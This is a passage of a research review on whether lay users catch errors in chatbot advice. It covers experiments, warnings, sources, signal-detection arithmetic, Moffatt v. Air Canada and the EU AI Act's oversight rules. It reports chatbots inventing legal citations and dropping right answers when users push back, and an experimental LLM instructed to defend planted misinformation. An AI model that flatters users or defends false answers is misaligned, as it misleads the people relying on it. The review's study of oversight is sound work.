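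The comparison can show whether lay trust follows physicians' views of accuracy from one answer to the next. For Gemini it did to some extent (r = 0.47), but for GPT-5 (r = 0.03) and Claude (r = 0.12) there was hardly any relationship. Part of the reason is that people within each group disagreed. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people, and inconsistent ratings can't correlate strongly with anything:

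Highest correlation to expect = √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5

By this rough standard, lay trust in Gemini's answers correlated with the physicians' ratings about as strongly as it could have, while trust in the other two models' answers hardly correlated with them. With 30 answers per model, the differences between these correlations are uncertain too.

The comparison can't show how many errors either group would catch, because the researchers planted none and the physicians flagged almost no invented facts. A lay rater who gave every answer a 4 for trustworthiness might have been right. The physicians' opinions also served as the standard of accuracy, so nobody tested whether the physicians would have missed something. Shekar and colleagues' experiment has the same problem, because physicians decided which of GPT-3's answers counted as accurate.

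In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) came closer to giving experts and non-experts the same test by adapting a task that their team had earlier given to members of the public. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. In fact the drug worked equally well for both halves, with 70% of patients recovering if they took it and 20% if they didn't. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

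The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. Members of the public had made the same mistake in the earlier study.

The physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled highly sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. Feedback helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but those participants learned the right answer whatever they chose, while the physicians' feedback depended on what they did.

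In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for patients with the favorable label and 47.2 for the others.

Because the disease did not exist, these physicians couldn't use their knowledge of the field. The results suggest that years of medical practice do not, by themselves, make people better at noticing evidence against an AI, but they reveal little about how the same physicians would handle an illness they knew. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that trusting a classification can be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. The earlier study did not describe its labels as coming from an AI, so the comparison between doctors and the public is inexact.

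### Does AI literacy help?

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores considerably. The training may have protected them somewhat, but the trial included no untrained physicians to compare them with.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students managed their use of an LLM during a science task but had little effect on how they rated their own AI knowledge. Those ratings did not predict how students behaved with the LLM or how well they did on the task. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports a mismatch between self-reported and objectively tested AI literacy. Asking people whether they understand AI's limits is therefore a poor way to find out who will catch its errors.

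People who know more about AI may also overrate their own judgment. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested how well people judged AI-generated video. Those who reported greater AI literacy and more use of generative AI performed better, but they were also more overconfident on all three measures. Older participants performed worse, but their self-ratings were not correspondingly lower. Recognizing an AI-made video is a different skill from noticing wrong advice, so the result may not carry over. If it does, an AI-literate user could be somewhat better at spotting errors but less inclined to check answers that seem fine.

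There is less evidence on whether careful thinking helps. Psychologists measure one version of it as need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thought. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists' need for cognition had no significant effect on their trust in an AI or their reliance on it. This may be because the AI gave only a classification, with no reasoning to examine. A chatbot's long explanation offers more to examine, but someone without knowledge of the field may just find more reasons to believe it.

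Dermatologists in the same experiment relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, and relied little on the AI overall, according to *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. That 2026 pilot study got a very different result from its own sample, mostly nurses, who read short primary care cases. They trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The results may differ partly because the dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field. The nurses' results also suggest that a professional can sense that something is wrong and accept the advice anyway.

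### Do professionals' results set a limit for lay users?

On average, lay users probably miss at least as many of an AI's errors as doctors do when both read the same answer and consult nothing else, because a doctor can notice nearly everything a lay reader can and knows more medicine. The least experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment showed almost no ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, even though they had far more training than a patient.

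Lay users could, however, score higher than the professionals did. The share of errors people catch depends on how the AI presents its answer as well as on their expertise. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists rejected about 70% to 75% of wrong diagnoses when they saw a single one, but only 20% to 37% of wrong first diagnoses when they saw a list of five. Researchers who test doctors also usually choose cases that are hard for doctors, but chatbots make some mistakes that people can notice without training, such as giving a British user an Australian emergency number. A lay user may even have an advantage when the error concerns their own circumstances. Someone who lives alone will see at once that advice to have their partner watch for symptoms overnight doesn't suit them, while a doctor reading the same reply might not.

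Professionals may also behave differently at work than in an experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. Their clinical notes were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not received one, so there was no sign that they copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. The notes could still look alike if doctors missed an occasional chatbot error, but the result is a reason not to assume that laboratory rates of automation bias hold in clinical practice.

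Most importantly, users can also catch errors by checking another source. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were not supposed to look anything up, but a patient at home can open another website or call a pharmacist. Similarly, someone with no legal training who searched for a case the AI had invented would find the error that many lawyers have missed.

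## When do users check, and what helps them catch errors?

A user who can't recognize an error may still find it by checking another source. In experiments that recorded which sources people opened, some participants checked almost every answer and others checked none. Overall, participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. General warnings have done little to change this. Aids seem to work better when they make checking quicker or show users where an error is likely.

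### What people do unprompted

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Participants saw the chatbot's answer to every question, and three of the six were wrong. They could ask the chatbot more questions, open a Google search with a button, or go anywhere else online, while a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. One question asked which non-primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered Asian elephants, but the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins.

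Most participants either checked consistently or didn't check at all. Eighty-two visited an ordinary website for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. There was no measurable difference in how often they checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Most participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but this evidently didn't help them pick out the answers that were wrong.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more asked the chatbot more questions and visited other sources less. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with about 93% lower odds of visiting an ordinary website. They treat trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the quiz, so some participants may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

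Half of the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" Warmth didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result because the effect on right answers was not statistically significant. But the two estimates were nearly the same size (the odds were 2.1 times as high for wrong answers and 1.9 times for right ones), so warmth probably made people more inclined to agree whether an answer was right or wrong. That would be a change in response bias, like the one that small talk may have caused in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

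Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better scores. One likely reason is that the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results. Participants who checked could therefore easily find support for the error. For example, the chatbot sometimes said Venezuela has more plant species than Colombia, and the same claim appeared on a Wikipedia page. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

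Ordinary users probably check less than these participants did. Each question page had a search button, participants earned a small bonus for right answers, and most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Why links go unopened

In one study, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. In another, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health in July 2025. One of the assistant's three replies contained an error. Each reply linked to two pages of accurate information, but 38 of the 57 participants clicked no links.

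The assistant was either friendly, with jokes and emojis, or scientific, with statistics. Participants opened source pages more often with the friendly version, but four people opened them more than 20 times each, so this result is fragile in such a small sample. When the assistant was friendly, participants with low health literacy clicked fewer links than those with high health literacy. When it was scientific, they clicked more. Degachi and colleagues suggest that some readers may have turned to the sources because the scientific replies were hard to understand. Neither the assistant's persona nor participants' health literacy measurably affected how often they agreed with the assistant or answered correctly.

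Participants' comments help explain why so few clicked. One wrote, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place." Some would open a link to learn more, but not to check a statement. Links can also reassure people who never open them. Another participant was satisfied partly because the assistant had provided links, though they hadn't checked them.

### Habits that go with overreliance

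Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people work with a chatbot as well as what they open. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, 77 people used a version of GPT-4 that gave planted misinformation. They ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized an article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. The researchers recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and looked for patterns associated with heavier or lighter overreliance.

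| Behavior | Heavier overreliance | Lighter overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Five or six times a minute, without editing | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterward |
| Starting the task | No clear pattern | Read the task carefully first |
| Consulting the LLM | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then worked alone |
| Editing | Moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
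| Pausing before a follow-up question | Questioned the answer, then accepted it | No clear pattern |

Only nine participants showed the last pattern, all on the survival task. Their follow-up questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported that the LLM had been convincing when they argued with it. These participants were suspicious, but they raised their doubts with the LLM itself, which the researchers had told to defend its false ranking. An ordinary chatbot might have admitted the mistake. But Liu and colleagues also cite research in which LLMs abandoned right answers when users challenged them, so a changed answer is not good evidence either.

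These patterns don't show that copying text causes people to miss errors. Someone in a hurry may both copy more and check less. The time limit and the instruction to use the LLM probably encouraged shortcuts.

### When a chatbot asks questions first

Chatbots that ask for missing facts can give safer advice, as the experiments on symptoms suggested, but their questions may also make users less careful with the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the assistant's three responses broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find these errors without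 opening a source.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more responses, both right and wrong, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The measure of that ability, d′, is rough because participants could also reject a right response that didn't suit their taste. After the assistant asked questions, participants accepted 60% of responses with an error in a part it had asked about, compared with 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They may have felt that the assistant already understood what they needed in the parts it had asked about.

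The experiment also shows that a vague suspicion does little to stop people from accepting errors. At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People may misremember what they suspected, but the gap is large. It suggests that an aid has to help users find the specific error, not just make them uneasy.

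In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error they could see by comparing the response with the requirements on the screen. Only one found a factual error that required opening a source.

### The cost of checking

The pilot's result makes sense if people weigh the effort of a check against what they expect to gain from it. Roughly, a check is worthwhile when:

Chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals the error × harm avoided > cost of checking

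Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a five-minute search reveals half of the errors. The search is worthwhile only if a mistake would be as bad for the user as losing more than 100 minutes. If the check took 30 seconds, that threshold would fall to ten minutes. If the user knew that this kind of answer was wrong 40% of the time, the threshold for the five-minute search would be 25 minutes.

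Few people would do this calculation, but it suggests which aids should help. An aid can make checking easier, make checks more likely to reveal an error, or identify the answers most likely to be wrong. To be useful, it must also reduce users' acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones.

### General warnings

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes does none of these things. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's own warning in a randomized trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. Half also saw a prominent message that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

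The warning didn't change how often students took the advice. But the researchers had made every case ambiguous, so switching diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the warning would have helped students recognize bad advice.

A more detailed disclaimer also had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found a chatbot or how credible they found its answers. In a German study from October 2023, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had read about the data sources, but excluding them did not substantially change the results. The chatbot's answers were accurate, so a more effective disclaimer would only have made people doubt good information.

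Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest aids for organizations to add, but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They also describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an intervention focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

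Explanations often serve mainly to argue for an answer rather than to help users check it. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered factual questions using an LLM that gave answers with or without explanations and sources. According to a summary by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent.

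Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Inconsistencies are even easier to check. If an answer gives an appeal deadline of 30 days in one sentence and 60 in another, the reader can see that something is wrong without consulting another source. But this works only when the chatbot happens to contradict itself.

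The benefit of sources is harder to interpret, because participants opened them only 22% to 28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kim and colleagues had chosen reliable sources with correct information, so participants may have reacted to a source's reputation more than to its contents. Degachi and colleagues report that participants who clicked on sources made better decisions, but those participants may also have been more careful. Real chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, and a plausible citation misled even the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment.

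Explanations can also do more harm than good for people who are still learning a field. In a randomized trial reported in *Study* (Solan, 2026), misleading AI explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations.

### Evidence beside the answer

Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A small open-weight LLM, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each claim was true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to reveal two documents that the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

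Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers also varied the explanation. Some participants read an argument for the verdict, others read about what made the AI more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Approximate d′ |
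|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Argument for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

Participants distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones better than lay users did in most of the experiments on health advice. They did about equally well with every kind of explanation. Of those who read an explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who did not read one, but their decisions were apparently no worse. Some used the documents to catch flaws in the explanation.

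Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. *Catch Me if You Search* compared users with and without search results, and the results helped. The conditions in Warren and colleagues' experiment also favored skepticism. Participants knew that their job was to evaluate the AI, and they could choose to do more research without having to do any. A tenant with a chatbot's answer and a deadline next week would have to do that research.

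People can also misjudge the quality of evidence. The researchers removed the documents' sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess where a document came from, and some found a document more credible because it contained statistics.

### Showing where errors are likely

An aid can also help users identify which answers to doubt. In an experiment reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of situations where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped them find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in all three domains tested.

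A description such as "this assistant often gets deadlines wrong when a government agency is involved" could help users tell wrong answers from right ones, because they would know which answers to doubt. But someone first has to discover where the AI fails, and the description may become outdated when the company changes the model.

Highlighting the parts of an answer to which the model assigns low confidence would be even more specific. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting on law school admission questions and numerical estimates, along with a disclaimer and advice that implied the answer so that people had to work it out. Blanchard and colleagues think highlighting can change behavior, but doubt that an organization would mark parts of its own advice as uncertain.

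Like hedging, highlighting can't expose mistakes made with high confidence, and users might trust those mistakes more because nothing in them is highlighted.

Making people work out an answer has the drawback of adding effort. Liu and colleagues note that aids that force people to think before accepting advice can also lead them to reject good advice.

### Asking a second AI

Asking another chatbot is one of the easiest ways to check an answer. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited other AI sources, including AI summaries in search engines, scored higher, while those who visited ordinary websites did not. The researchers therefore suggest using a second AI to verify the first.

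Their more detailed results are less encouraging. People who consulted other AI sources more were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these sources. So the people who consulted more may have been people who would have done well anyway. Consulting AI sources was also associated with accepting the chatbot's right answers, but it had no significant association with accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions that other AI systems also tend to get wrong.

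How well a second AI helps users catch the first one's errors depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. They give the same wrong answer to 12 questions, and each gets eight wrong that the other gets right. A user who distrusts the first chatbot whenever they disagree will doubt eight of its 20 wrong answers and eight of its 80 right ones. That is a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, for a d′ of about 1.0. The second chatbot would be a better detector than most lay users in the experiments so far, but it would still miss 12 of the 20 errors.

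When the chatbots disagree in this example, the first chatbot is right half the time, so the user still has to find out which one to believe. When they agree, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 80% to 86%. In some fields, chatbots may share even more of their mistakes, as they did in Manrique and colleagues' test on Colombian law.

### Checking only what matters

People ask chatbots to save time, and checking everything would remove that benefit. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking. Someone who looked up each of them would have done most of the research without the chatbot, so the person who wanted information in one place was not being unreasonable.

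Users can avoid most of the harm without checking everything. Checks are most valuable where a mistake would do serious harm or is especially likely. A parent who asks about a child's fever could check the dose of medicine and skip the explanation of what causes fevers. A tenant facing eviction could check the deadline for responding to the court and ignore the history of the law. Automatic tools can check for some errors, such as invented legal citations, with almost no effort from the user.

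Systems could also prompt users to check an answer when they are most likely to skip it. Liu and colleagues suggest that when someone repeatedly pastes an LLM's text, the system could highlight the names and numbers in it and look for supporting evidence. If someone keeps asking similar questions, the system could suggest another source. They haven't tested whether these prompts work, and frequent prompts might become as easy to ignore as a general warning.

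Without help, users may not focus their checks on the answers that are wrong. In experiments by Yazan et al. and Zheng et al., participants opened sources about as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

Omissions are the hardest errors to check for, because there is no sentence for the user to pick out. Asking "What facts would change this advice?" might reveal some of them and would take only one more message, but none of these experiments tested it.

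## Can users be counted on as a safeguard?

A company with a popular chatbot can't have staff read every answer before it reaches the user, so the last check usually falls to the user. The case for user oversight has four premises. Users see the advice before they act on it. They can recognize an error, either directly or by checking. They will reject advice they find wrong. And they have good reason to be careful, because mistakes harm them. If all four held, most errors would do no harm.

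### Testing the premises

Chatbot users see the system's answer, so they have a better chance of noticing a mistake than many other people affected by AI. A person refused a loan because of a credit-scoring system, for example, may see only the refusal. But chatbot users see only the text of one answer. They can't see an emergency precaution it left out, a company's instruction to promote a particular fund, or the different advice the same chatbot gives other people.

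Users can recognize some errors, but not many. In most experiments that allow an estimate, lay users' sensitivity to errors (d′) was between about 0.3 and 1. A user who rejects one in ten right answers would catch about 16% of the wrong ones with a d′ of 0.3, and about 39% with a d′ of 1.

Users also don't always act on their doubts. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who suspected an error but couldn't identify it accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time. One reason, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, is that people may default to the model's output when evaluating it would take too much of their limited time and mental capacity. Rejecting advice also leaves the user without an answer. A tenant who distrusts a chatbot's account of an eviction notice still has to reply to the notice.

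Users often bear only part of the harm from an AI advisor's mistakes. A child may take the wrong dose of medicine because a parent relied on the AI, and an opposing party may have to pay a lawyer to respond to citations to cases that don't exist. Even when users bear all the harm, it makes them careful only if they expect an error or find out about one afterward. An investor who is advised to buy an overpriced fund may overpay for 30 years without noticing the mistake.

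These weaknesses compound. If a user doubts half of the wrong answers, checks half of those, finds the error in half of the checks, and always rejects the advice after finding one, the user stops only one error in eight.

Reports of harm confirm that users' checking sometimes fails, but they don't show how often. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed that somebody had used an AI system without adequate verification or supervision. Such cases increased between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and remained a sizable share of all reported incidents. The database covers all kinds of AI and doesn't record errors that users caught.

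### When only 1% of answers are wrong

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the answers that users reject are right. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, a user rejects 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table applies the same rejection rates to more accurate advisors. The last column shows how much more harmful following a wrong answer must be than rejecting a right one for the user's rejections to do more good than harm.

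| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught, per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified | Error rate among accepted answers | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 14.3% | 8.9% | 6 |
| 1% | 3 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 1.5% | 0.88% | 66 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 of 1 | 200 of 999 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 666 |

A ratio of 66 is plausible for some decisions. For example, following advice to ignore a heart attack is far more than 66 times as bad as making an unnecessary phone call. But for most everyday questions, this user would be better off accepting everything the second advisor wrote.

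Signal detection theory gives a general rule for how reluctant a user should be to reject an answer:

Best β = (share of answers that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right answer ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the ratio of right to wrong answers rises from 9 to 99, so the best β (how strong the evidence of an error must be before the user rejects an answer) becomes 11 times as high. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best β rises from 1 to 11. At a β of 11, a user whose ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) is only 0.32 would reject practically nothing.

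Real users don't calculate β, but experience can push them the same way. Suppose the user in the table gets tired of false alarms and starts rejecting only 2% of right answers. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, d′, stays the same, but they now reject only about 4% of wrong answers, so they have almost stopped acting as a safeguard.

This isn't necessarily bad for the user, because going from the first advisor to the second prevents 90 errors per 1,000 answers, far more than the user's checking did. But it's dangerous to assume that users will still catch 30% of the errors when the advisor is wrong only 1% of the time.

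### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

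Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to radiologists' normal screening work, in which cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When half of the mammograms in a test showed cancer, radiologists missed 12%.

This effect seems to come mostly from people becoming less willing to report a target, rather than less able to detect one. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, so they also raised fewer false alarms. Some of the misses may be hasty responses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response.

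Reading a chatbot's advice differs from these tasks in ways that could make errors easier or harder to notice. People searching for a tool know what one looks like and that their job is to find it, whereas a chatbot's user is trying to settle a question and may not be looking for errors. On the other hand, users can take as long as they like to read an answer and can go back to it later. The closest evidence on chatbots comes from Jones and colleagues' experiment, in which participants who knew that an advisor had a perfect record were more easily talked out of a correct answer than those who had received no feedback.

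Airports partly counter the problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners used to finding weapons. A company could hardly do the same with medical advice, because it would have to give real patients wrong answers on purpose and either hope they noticed or correct each answer before the patients acted on it.

### "Check important info"

ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Users have to work out for themselves which information is important and how to check it. In a trial, Kıyak and colleagues found that a prominent version of the notice didn't change how often medical students took the advice.

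The terms of use put the responsibility more firmly on users than the notice does. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, OpenAI's terms of use include a clause that any use of its output is at the user's "sole risk". Users also agree not to treat the output as their only source of factual information. Someone who followed this clause to the letter would look up every factual answer elsewhere and lose much of the time they had hoped to save.

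OpenAI's terms also restrict using its services to give tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves from claims. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, thinks people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser.

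Leong's point is reasonable, and most users probably know that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. But knowing this doesn't help a tenant judge whether the notice period in an answer is right. The terms are also hard to reconcile with how the product behaves, since a chatbot will usually answer a detailed question about a lease with tailored advice.

Businesses that buy access to the models take on a similar duty. OpenAI's *Business terms* make them solely responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate and suitable for their purpose, with human review where appropriate. A business can at least hire someone to do this. But if it uses the model to run a chatbot for its own customers, it may add a disclaimer that passes the job on to them. Those customers never agreed to those terms and know less about the system than either company.

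These terms set out who is responsible for checking an answer, or which party bears the loss, but they are not evidence that the user is able to check it. They may also not hold up legally, particularly when a company's chatbot provides information on the company's behalf.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the dispute over Jake Moffatt's refund, Air Canada argued that he could have checked its chatbot's answer against the page the chatbot had linked to. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

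Moffatt won their claim for negligent misrepresentation by proving five things: Air Canada owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it was negligent in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. User oversight bears most directly on the fourth. If a sensible customer would have checked the answer, relying on it without checking was unreasonable and the claim fails. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable.

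Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It said a chatbot is part of the company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid for the two flights and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 Canadian dollars.

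The decision is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but didn't give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so the tribunal never considered whether such terms could have protected the airline. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, notes that Air Canada also appears not to have relied on website terms disclaiming liability. The airline gave no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot, which might have helped it argue that the wrong answer was not negligent. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association article, the chatbot was not developed using AI. If so, the case applies long-standing law about automated systems and leaves open how courts will treat an LLM.

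A case with a prominent warning could therefore end differently, because the warning might make it less reasonable to rely on the output without checking it. Blanchard and colleagues nonetheless think disclosure gives organizations only limited protection. They compare *Moffatt* with court sanctions against lawyers who filed invented citations. In both, responsibility seems to depend on whether the organization or professional verified the output, and a general admission that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

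Moffatt's experience also shows how much effort it takes to get an error corrected after the user has missed it. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and wrote to the airline repeatedly over the winter. On February 8, 2023, almost three months after the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The tribunal's decision came a year after that. Customers who paid the full fare without complaining would have given the airline no reason to check the chatbot.

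### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, and it demands much more of the people who oversee them than of people who ask a chatbot for advice. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. A general chatbot asked about a rash or a lease is not ordinarily high-risk, but a specialized product can be, for instance if it is a medical device.

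*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

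Deployers, the organizations that use such systems, also have duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them in the work.

These provisions do not protect someone asking AI for personal advice. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. These users have no duty to oversee the system, and the provisions do not require anyone to prepare them to do so.

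Users do get a notice that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must give this notice at the start of the first interaction, unless the use of AI would already be obvious to an average person who is "reasonably well-informed, circumspect, and observant". According to the Commission, the notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content". It might help someone who had mistaken the chatbot for an employee adjust their overall level of trust, but it can't help them decide which answers to trust, because it is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

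| | Person overseeing a high-risk system | Person asking a general chatbot for personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Necessary competence and training | None |
| Information about the system | Its abilities and limits, how to interpret its output, the risk of automation bias | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Support | The deployer must provide it | None required |
| Power over the output | Can disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system | Can ignore the advice |
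| When the rules apply | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2026 |

The notice for chatbot users already applies, but the requirement for trained overseers is not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the requirement will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products under Annex I.

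The amendment also softened the Act's rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI systems on an organization's behalf, so a bank has to help its employees understand its chatbot, but not its customers.

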